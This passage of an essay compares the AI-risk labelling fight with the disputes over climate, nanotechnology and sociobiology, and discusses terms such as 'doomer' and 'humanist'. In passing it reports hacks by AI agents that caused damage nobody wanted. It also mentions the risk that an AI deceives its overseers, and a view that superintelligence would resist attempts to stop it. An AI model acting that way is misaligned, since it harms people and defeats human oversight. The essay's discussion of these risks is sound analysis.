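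Researchers have now done some of those experiments. At CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, they attach a carbon pair to the tip of a "tool" molecule and bring a silicon surface towards it until the carbon bonds to the silicon. When they pull the two apart, the bond between the carbon and the tool breaks and the carbon stays on the silicon. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four steps, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). The team included Ralph Merkle, whose calculations Drexler had cited against Smalley in 2003.

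These results favour Drexler on one disputed point. Smalley had doubted that anyone could do such precise chemistry with only dry surfaces and a vacuum, and the company did it. But Smalley's warning about unwanted reactions was reasonable. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on bare silicon and deposited carbon in only 54% of attempts. When they wanted to remove silicon atoms, they redesigned the tool, mainly by replacing one of its atoms, and it worked all 163 times. As Drexler had said, the way to fix a reaction that gives the wrong product is to change the reactants or the conditions.

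Nobody has built an assembler, however. The chance that all four of Cowie and colleagues' steps succeed is about 70%. A product that needed 1,000 steps, each with a 97% chance of working, would be practically impossible to make without some way to correct errors. The experiments on carbon also took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Smalley died in 2005, and even part of the question wasn't settled until a laboratory was willing to try, more than 20 years after his last letter.

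### A public with few opinions

While experts argued about nanotechnology, most Americans had barely heard of it, which made it a good subject for testing how people form opinions about a new risk. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 survey of 1,862 people. About 1,500 of them read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology, and over 80% of this group had heard little or nothing about it. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph about possible benefits, such as better medical treatments, and one about possible risks, such as harm from inhaling tiny particles. Everyone then judged whether the benefits outweighed the risks, on a scale from 1 to 4 where higher scores were more favourable.

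Earlier polls had found that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it more, so many commentators expected information to win the public over. The information had no overall effect (the average was 2.66 without it and 2.65 with it), but it divided people by their values. "Hierarchical individualists", who are comfortable with authority and dislike restrictions on markets, averaged 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it. "Egalitarian communitarians", who are more suspicious of business and inequality, averaged 2.73 without it and 2.57 with it.

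The people who already knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about guns, nuclear power and mad cow disease. Learning about nanotechnology could hardly have reduced those other worries. Kahan and colleagues concluded that some people's outlook makes them both curious about new technology and relaxed about its dangers. The same reasoning applies to the claim that AI skeptics would worry more if they read more AI safety research.

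*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) found modest polarisation. The two groups' averages moved apart by 0.32 points, about a tenth of the scale. The 350 informed participants were spread over four types of values, so each average rests on few people. The study also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction. Democrats and Republicans did not diverge significantly.

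The text that participants read did not mention a factional label, a party or a leader. People can therefore begin to divide over a technology before anyone has told them which side they are on, but the division will not necessarily grow. When the results came out, John Gastil, one of the researchers, said in a statement from the Nanotechnology Project that attitudes might divide as they had over nuclear power and climate change. But nanotechnology never became a major issue between the American parties, probably in part because no prominent politician made it one. This suggests that leaders have to exploit a difference in values before it becomes a lasting political division.

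### Sociobiology

In 1975 the Harvard biologist Edward O. Wilson published *Sociobiology: The New Synthesis*, which set out to explain social behaviour by natural selection. Nearly all of it was about animals, but the last of its 27 chapters extended the approach to humans, including sex roles, warfare and religion.

That November, 16 members of a group of Boston-area academics and others published a letter in the *New York Review of Books*. The signers included Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who worked in Wilson's department. They called the book "biological determinism", the view that genes fix how people behave, and linked it to earlier theories that had helped justify sterilisation laws and the gas chambers of Nazi Germany. Other critics called Wilson a racist and a sexist. He responded with labels of his own, accusing the group of "academic vigilantism" and attributing its objections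 to Marxism. Some of the critics, including Lewontin, were Marxists.

The worst incident came in February 1978 at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Protesters took over the stage, accused Wilson of genocide and poured water on his head. Gould, who was on the same panel, condemned them. Wilson's career suffered little. He kept his post at Harvard, received the National Medal of Science and won a Pulitzer Prize for *On Human Nature*, his 1978 book on the same theme. In 1976, members of the American Anthropological Association considered a motion against sociobiology but rejected it after Margaret Mead compared the motion to book burning. The harm to less famous researchers is harder to trace.

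In *Defenders of the Truth* (2000), Ullica Segerstråle, a sociologist who interviewed many of the participants, argued that both sides were sincerely defending what they thought good science required, and not only their politics. Wilson wanted a bold theory covering everything from ants to people, and expected later research to correct its mistakes. Lewontin thought that scientists should not make claims about human nature until they understood the genes involved, because weak claims of that kind do harm. For Lewontin and his allies, the scientific and moral objections therefore supported each other. They believed that political bias had produced bad science, and looked for the bias in Wilson's text. Segerstråle also observed that the dispute brought both sides an audience for ideas they had held before Wilson's book appeared.

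The moral charge made the scientific questions harder to discuss, but it did not stop researchers from examining them. One of the book's main ideas came from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who had shown in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread if

*rb* > *c*

where *b* is the benefit to the relative, *c* is the cost to the helper, and *r* is how closely they are related. For full siblings *r* is ½, so an animal that dies to save its siblings can still spread the gene if it saves more than two of them. Biologists could test this kind of reasoning. Paul Sherman, for example, reported in 1977 that female ground squirrels were more likely to give alarm calls, which attract predators to the caller, when they had relatives nearby.

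The critics' scientific objections also had a lasting influence. In 1979 Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists too readily invent a story about why each trait is useful, when some traits are by-products of others. In 1985 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in detail that much of the work on animals was careful, but that popular claims about humans went far beyond the evidence. Readers could judge both arguments without knowing the critics' politics.

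The political labels fitted some people badly. Robert Trivers, whose theories were central to the book, later joined the Black Panther Party. In 2007 Joshua Tybur, Geoffrey Miller and Steven Gangestad surveyed 168 American doctoral students in psychology and found that those who used evolutionary explanations were no more conservative than the others. But historians who read Wilson's papers after he died in 2021 found letters in which he privately supported J. Philippe Rushton, a psychologist notorious for claims about racial differences in intelligence. The letters make the critics' suspicion of Wilson more reasonable than it seemed to his defenders at the time, but they aren't evidence against Hamilton's inequality or the squirrel research.

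The dispute faded without a clear end. Evolutionary explanations of animal behaviour became standard, and in a 1989 poll the officers and fellows of the Animal Behavior Society rated Wilson's book the most important ever written on the subject. Much of the research continued under the names "behavioural ecology" or "evolutionary psychology", and fewer people called themselves sociobiologists. Scientists still disagree on how much natural selection explains about human societies.

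### How the AI dispute compares

The three disputes differed in what evidence could settle, and the AI dispute shares some features with each of them.

| | Climate change | Nanotechnology | Sociobiology | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central question | Are humans warming the planet? | Can machines build things molecule by molecule? | How far does evolution explain human behaviour? | Could AI cause a catastrophe? |
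| Main evidence during the dispute | Measurements of warming under way | Designs and calculations | Studies of animals | Tests of present systems and arguments about future ones |
| Main accusation | Dishonesty or exaggeration | Fantasy | Serving racism | Fantasy, self-interest or recklessness |
| Who applied most of the labels | Politicians, campaigners and scientists | Scientists and an industry group | Academics and activists | All of these, and the US government |
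| Did opinion divide by party? | Yes, strongly | No | Not noticeably | It has started to |

The AI dispute resembles the climate dispute most in its politics. Large companies have a financial stake in the outcome, a president has taken a side, and voters have begun to divide. The state of the science is very different. "Denier" implies that someone refuses to accept existing evidence, and climate scientists had that evidence. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about the risk of extinction, and were divided over it in the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cited. The evidence therefore doesn't yet justify calling someone an "AI risk denier", or calling someone an "alarmist" as though experts had shown that AI is safe.

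The arguments over nanotechnology are a closer match for those over AI risk. Drexler, like many people in AI, both promoted a technology and warned that it could be disastrous. Opponents called the warning science fiction, and some feared that it would frighten the public and reduce funding. Drexler himself later worked on AI risk at Oxford. Experts could also make progress on the technical questions at the center of the nanotechnology dispute, as they can on whether an AI system's overseers would detect deception. A big difference is that the US government spent almost nothing on assemblers, whereas companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build more capable AI.

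Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL charge is the nearest equivalent of the 1975 letter about Wilson. Both connect a current research programme to eugenics, and both combine that historical accusation with scientific criticism. The sociobiology dispute suggests that people can accept the criticism without the accusation, since biologists who rejected the comparison with Nazi Germany still found Gould and Lewontin's warning about untested stories useful. Gebru and Torres's point about testing systems that have no defined purpose could also prove useful to people who reject the link to eugenics.

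People can pick whichever precedent suits them. Someone worried about AI may cite climate change, where the people called alarmists were right about the warming, while someone unworried may cite nanotechnology, where the feared machines never arrived. But Drexler's warning was about what could happen if somebody built self-copying assemblers. Nobody has, so the absence of a disaster doesn't show that the warning was wrong. The warning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also conditional, in this case on somebody building superintelligent AI, which several companies are trying to do.

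All three comparisons fail for the same reason, which is that the central claims about AI concern events that have not happened. Climate scientists also made predictions, but these were confirmed or refuted gradually. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections from models published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed, and 14 were consistent with it after adjusting for actual emissions and other influences. Suppose one theory predicts warming of 0.2°C per decade and another predicts none, and that natural variation in each decade's change has a standard deviation of 0.1°C. A decade that warms by 0.2°C is then about seven times as likely under the first theory (*e*², or 7.4). Three such decades, if independent, are about 400 times as likely.

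Years without an AI catastrophe provide much weaker evidence. Suppose one person thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction in the next decade, another thinks there is a 0.1% chance, and an observer considers them equally likely to be right. If everyone survives the decade, the observer should still think there is a 47% chance that the first person was right, because that person also put the chance of survival at 90%. Researchers can test smaller claims about present systems, but how much the results reveal about a more capable system is also in dispute.

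## Rejecting, adopting and replacing labels

Most sociobiologists dropped their field's damaged name, and Drexler renamed his field after other scientists took over the word "nanotechnology". People called "doomers" or "effective altruists" in the AI dispute have also responded in several other ways.

### The argument over saying "doomer"

Members of LessWrong debated in 2023 whether to stop using "doomer". The case against the word ran roughly as follows.

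1. A forecast should be open to revision. Someone who thinks, on present evidence, that AI will probably end badly can change their mind next month. Calling that person a doomer makes the belief sound like a lasting trait or a commitment.
2. People argue badly about anything that has become part of their identity, as the programmer and investor Paul Graham observed of politics and religion.
3. People tend to share the beliefs of those around them, so clusters of opinion already exist. Naming the clusters turns them into tribes.
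4. Outsiders apply the word, often as an insult. It also recalls "OK boomer", a phrase for mocking the old.
5. Nobody agrees on what it means. The member who made this case had assumed it referred to a P(doom) above 80%, but people at a party gave several other definitions.
6. It is better to state the belief, as in "people who assign 80+% to doom". If a short name is unavoidable, "AI pessimist" or "AI concerned" is more neutral. A longer phrase makes it slightly harder to talk about people, which may be an advantage when the arguments matter more.

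Some evidence supports the first step. In 1999 the psychologists Susan Gelman and Gail Heyman told some children that a girl called Rose was "a carrot-eater" and others that she ate carrots whenever she could. Children who heard the noun were more likely to expect her to keep eating them. But this concerns what listeners infer about someone else. Nobody seems to have tested whether people called doomers become less willing to change their minds.

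Several commenters replied that they needed a short word. One used "doomer" for a set of beliefs common on LessWrong, of which pessimism was only one. Another pointed out that "AI pessimist" would also describe Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, fierce critics of the people called doomers.

The best reply came from a commenter who made a political argument. The people being labelled used to call themselves the AI safety community, but Eliezer Yudkowsky had urged them to replace that name with "AI notkilleveryoneism", which few adopted. They were also spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme, so other people needed a name for them. The commenter had to choose between an inaccurate name and a rude one, chose the rude one, and promised to switch as soon as the movement agreed on something better.

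It is fair to ask an organised movement to find a name for itself, but less fair to ask the same of someone like Geoffrey Hinton, who has made a forecast and has no duty to find a name for everyone who agrees with it.

Others said that every name for a group leaves out detail, and that people accept "rationalist" and "effective altruist" without complaint. The defender of the original argument replied that people chose those names for themselves, and that they describe broad outlooks people seldom abandon, whereas a forecast about AI should change with the evidence. One commenter blamed social media for the tribalism and thought avoiding a single word would make almost no difference.

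### Adopting the insult

Some groups have weakened an insult by using it themselves, as gay activists did with "queer". Psychologists call this reappropriation. *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels*, a 2013 paper by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, reports ten experiments on when people do this and what effects it has.

The Association for Psychological Science's *How To Defuse a Hateful Slur* describes an experiment in which volunteers thought of an insulting name for a group they belonged to. Half then recalled a time when the group had power, and half a time when it had none. Those who recalled the group having power were much more willing to apply the name to themselves. In a similar experiment, the group's power affected this willingness, but the individual's power did not.

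In other experiments, people felt more powerful after applying the insult to themselves, and observers saw both them and their group as more powerful. The word also seemed less negative afterwards. Two of these experiments averaged about 74 participants and found medium-sized effects (*d* between 0.52 and 0.65), according to *From self to ingroup reclaiming of homophobic epithets* (Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues, 2024).

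Bianchi and colleagues repeated the test with 158 gay men. Each recalled an occasion when he had applied a homophobic insult to himself, when another gay man had applied it to him, or when a heterosexual man had. On a scale from 1 to 7, the men rated the word's negativity at 4.33, 3.93 and 6.25 respectively. They rated their own sense of power at 5.19, 4.24 and 2.92.

These differences are large, but the occasions participants remembered probably differed in other ways besides who used the word. A joke among friends is more pleasant than abuse from a stranger, whatever words are used. This objection applies less to the experiments in which observers judged somebody else.

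Adopting an insult can also help the group at the adopter's expense. Cheng, Whitson and Wang (2025), in *I am, I am not*, compared people who reclaimed a slur ("I am X") with people who rejected it ("I am not X"). In one of the seven studies described in Kellogg Insight's *To Reclaim a Slur or Reject It?* (2026), participants believed they were chatting online with another participant called Minji, whose blog title either reclaimed or rejected a slur against Asians. Those who saw the reclaiming title were less likely to want Minji to lead their next task.

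Across the studies, reclaiming the word did more to weaken it, but observers found the speaker less likable and less deserving of a job or promotion. The backlash came mainly from people who think existing social hierarchies are fair.

Nobody has run these experiments with "doomer", but some of the conditions fit. Galinsky and colleagues found the effects only for derogatory words, and "doomer" is usually derogatory. The people it refers to also have some power as a group, since they include the heads of large laboratories. They are not an oppressed minority, but a group may not have to be one to reclaim an insult. Popa-Wyatt notes in *Reclamation* that supporters of Donald Trump adopted "deplorables" after Hillary Clinton used the word for half of them in 2016. Du, Zhou and Cutright (2025) found in *Bunch of jerks* that even companies can benefit from adopting an insult. Accelerationists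 have already done something similar by adopting a name that a critic popularised.

Other conditions fit "doomer" badly. According to Popa-Wyatt, the effect doesn't appear when people consider the contempt justified, as with "Nazi". Many people who say "doomer" do think the worry about AI deserves ridicule. Listeners also have to recognise that the speaker is reclaiming the word. In *Taming Uncivil Discourse*, Gibson, Epstein and Magarian (2020) asked Americans about The Slants, an Asian American band that chose its name to reclaim a slur. Those who saw that motive found the name less insulting. Someone who misses the irony in "I'm a doomer" may take it as an admission.

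The larger difficulty is that "doomer" contains a prediction. "Queer" can become a proud name once people stop thinking there is anything wrong with being gay, but people who proudly called themselves doomers would still sound as if they expected doom, and most of the people called doomers do not. The consequences for those who adopt the label could make this worse. A young researcher who thinks the risk is 5% has little reason to give up a job offer over a word, so the people who adopted it would tend to be the most alarmed.

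### Defending effective altruism

Effective altruists chose their own name, so when the Trump administration turned it into an insult, the obvious response was to defend the movement. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay about a child drowning in a pond helped inspire the movement, did so on 20 October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer, 2026). The 2026 piece appeared in Singer's newsletter and is written in the first person as Singer, but the page's metadata names Suzi Jamil as its author, so Jamil may have drafted it or only posted it.

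Singer defends effective altruism mainly by its record. The charity evaluator GiveWell has directed $1.4 billion to charities that it expects to save over 340,000 lives, about $4,100 per life. Singer argues that an administration that cut foreign aid is in no position to accuse effective altruists of "putting shrimp over families". Singer also says that they warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people wanted, and that recent hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have proved them right. Singer adds that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support it, while Trump's approval rating is deeply negative.

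Effective altruists' record on charity is a good answer to the claim that they don't care about people. The popularity comparison is weak because it sets the opinion of people who know the movement against the whole public's opinion of a president. Very few Americans know what effective altruism is, and people who take the trouble to learn about a movement are more likely to be sympathetic to it. The hacks show that AI agents can cause damage nobody wanted, but they are weaker evidence that a future system would wipe out humanity.

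Singer says much less about power, where the critics have a stronger case. Saving lives with malaria nets is irrelevant to whether a few donors have too much influence over AI policy. Singer even says that effective altruists "inspired" the heads of AI laboratories to call for pacing the frontier. Shyam Sankar could quote that to support his claim that the movement is an unseen force in the debate.

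The essay also contains the sentence "I am not an AI doomer." Cheng and colleagues' evidence suggests that such a denial protects the speaker but weakens the word less than reclaiming it would. *Challenge Your Stigma*, a review of research on how people cope with stigma, similarly warns that escaping a stigma can help an individual but leave the stigma unchanged or even stronger. The denial here implies that being a doomer is something to be ashamed of.

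### Choosing another name

Other effective altruists have stopped using the name. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety, because they want larger political alliances than a niche philosophy could attract. Another post, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, argues for keeping the name and making the transition to advanced AI part of what the movement stands for. It opposes both letting the movement fade and returning it to global health, animal welfare and charitable giving.

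A new name often inherits the reputation of the old one. Popa-Wyatt gives the example of "retarded", which people introduced in the 1960s because earlier words for the same group had become slurs. By the 1980s it was a slur too. Steven Pinker called this process the "euphemism treadmill" in 1994. A word gets much of its tone from how people feel about what it refers to, so if those feelings don't change, the replacement soon sounds the same. Changing a name works best when the old word was the problem, for example because it was obscure or misleading. That may be true of "effective altruism", but it is less true of "longtermism", because the idea was unpopular even when described without the name.

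Renaming can also look like concealment to opponents who already suspect it. Open Philanthropy is now Coefficient Giving, and articles that mention it often have to add the former name. Someone who switches from "effective altruist" to "AI safety researcher" may simply have changed priorities, but a critic can present the new label as a disguise.

A proposal from November 2026 would replace the people as well as the name. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that "humanists" should lead the opposition because effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future. It appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine launched by the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, had made a related charge there in September. His *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies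 imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about.

The name has advantages. It makes clear what the people who use it want to protect, it isn't associated with Sam Bankman-Fried, and a socialist and a religious conservative might both accept it. Some religious people might not, since "humanist" is also the usual word for someone who bases their ethics on reason and human welfare without a god. Hendrycks is also describing a real disagreement, because some people think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to succeed humanity, a view known as successionism.

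But a label for one side also implies something about the other. Calling the people who oppose AI companies "humanists" makes everyone else sound indifferent to human beings, or worse. This is unfair to an effective altruist who works on AI because they don't want anyone to die, and to an accelerationist who hopes that AI will cure cancer. "Decel" works the other way, by implying that everyone else favours progress.

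The proposal also joins two complaints that don't always apply to the same people. An employee with Anthropic shares may be determined to keep humans in charge, and a philosopher with no shares may welcome artificial successors. Records of who holds shares and who pays whom can reveal conflicts of interest, but identifying successionists requires asking people whether they would accept the replacement of humanity by happier machines. Many effective altruists would say no, and by that definition they would be humanists too.

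### Describing claims instead of people

Writers can avoid the problem by saying what people think. A typical sentence such as "Doomers want to stop AI" leaves out how likely they think disaster is, how they think it would happen and what exactly they would stop. A fuller version might be:

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, because it would have goals its makers did not intend and could overcome attempts to stop it. They therefore want a worldwide ban on building it.

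A critic can now attack the probability, the mechanism or the policy separately. The sentence also no longer includes people who don't hold the views it describes. Alexander fears extinction but doesn't want a ban. Many respondents to the survey of AI researchers that he cites might also count as "doomers" in the first version, but 72% of respondents asked for AI safety research to be given higher priority.

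The new sentence has 43 words instead of five, so an article that mentioned these people 20 times could not repeat it each time. The article could give the full description once and then write "supporters of a ban", which is nearly as short as "doomers" and stops applying to anyone who changes their mind about the ban.

The rewritten sentence also loses information about the group. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer". He accepts that Coxon is technically able and seems sincere, but argues that Coxon belonged to an organised ideological group before joining OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this group helped publicise the resignation. A sentence about Coxon's forecast would leave out these claims about the group. A writer can fix this by stating separately which group Coxon belonged to,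 when, and who helped with the post. Readers could then check those claims, which they can't do with "doomer".

A description can also turn into a badge, as King thinks P(doom) has, and "supporter of a ban" could go the same way.

### Reducing the hostility

Better wording may not help much if the two sides dislike each other anyway. The largest test of ways to reduce such dislike concerned Democrats and Republicans. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 short online treatments, chosen from 252 suggested by researchers and campaigners, on 32,059 Americans.

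They measured animosity by having participants rate the other party on a feeling thermometer and divide 50 cents between themselves and a stranger who supported that party. Participants who received no treatment gave the stranger 17.6 cents on average. The treatments raised this by an average of 2.2 cents.

On the combined scale from 0 to 100, 23 of the 25 treatments reduced animosity, and the average reduction was 5 points. The table shows some of the results.

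| Treatment | Reduction in animosity (points) |
|---|---|
| Video of British people with opposing politics getting on well | 10.5 |
| Article saying most Americans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of conflict | 10.2 |
| Article about a shared American identity | 9.2 |
| Quiz showing how much the parties agree on policy | 3.4 |
| Explanation of how upbringing shapes political beliefs | 1.8 |

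People warmed to their opponents more after seeing likable ones or reading about an identity they shared than after learning that the two sides agreed on policy. This is discouraging for critics of the "false binary", who stress that AI ethics and AI safety researchers support many of the same proposals. A video presenting the super-rich as a common enemy reduced animosity by less than 2 points. An alliance against AI companies might therefore leave its members disliking each other almost as much as before.

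The effects faded quickly. About two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 people again to see whether ten of the successful treatments, including the seven strongest, still had a detectable effect. Six did, and on average 32% of the original reduction remained. At that rate, the best treatment's 10.5-point reduction would shrink to about 3.4 points. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combined the results of 77 treatments and found an average reduction of 5.4 points, which also faded within two weeks. Giving people several treatments at once, or repeating them, made no substantial difference.

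It is doubtful that warmer feelings change opinions on policy. Voelkel and colleagues did not include views on ordinary policy questions among their eight main outcomes. Several treatments raised support for reforms such as automatic voter registration, but the most notable was a video about democracies collapsing, so people may have been responding to its content rather than to any new liking for their opponents. Treatments that reduced animosity also tended to reduce bias in judging political facts and opposition to cooperation between the parties.

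Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) tested the question more directly in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* In five experiments with 12,341 people, they changed participants' feelings about the parties by about as much as Americans' feelings had changed in three decades. Other scholars had predicted that less hostile citizens would be less likely to adopt their party's views. Broockman and his colleagues found effects on general attitudes towards other people, but no evidence of effects on many political outcomes. So a Republican who came to like Democrats might well keep the same opinion of AI audits.

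None of these treatments has been tried on people who argue about AI. Opponents in the adversarial collaboration worked together for eight weeks and still disagreed about the risk, which fits the same pattern. Getting on better would be worthwhile anyway, because it makes people more willing to keep talking.

### The case for keeping labels

"Exhausted majority" is itself a label, and it reduced hostility about as much as anything else in Voelkel and colleagues' test. A name can make people feel they belong together, which helps anyone who wants to organise. A student who worries about AI can search for "AI safety" and find courses, jobs and colleagues within an hour. People who thought the worriers were holding back progress could find each other by adding "e/acc" to their profiles. Both groups would have found it harder to recruit with a 43-word description than with a short name.

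Labels also let critics discuss unstated assumptions that many people share. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, criticise "longtermist abstractions". They say they take long-term risks seriously but see weaknesses in how people with extreme positions analyse them. Because the label describes a way of reasoning rather than a group of people, someone who has never called themselves a longtermist can consider whether the criticism applies to their own argument.

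Naming a group is most useful when the group has power that outsiders would otherwise miss. Wang used "effective altruist" to connect organisations that a reader might have thought were independent. Torres (2026), writing from the opposite political direction, argues in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that Anthropic's share sale will bring the movement billions of dollars. If that is right, the public has reason to know about it, and it is hard to explain without a name for the recipients.

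The danger is that people start to use the name in place of evidence. Torres also calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization", although Dario Amodei denies belonging to the movement. Reporters can't check whether a company is "basically" effective altruist until somebody defines what that means, but they can find out which Anthropic shareholders have pledged money to which charities, and how much.
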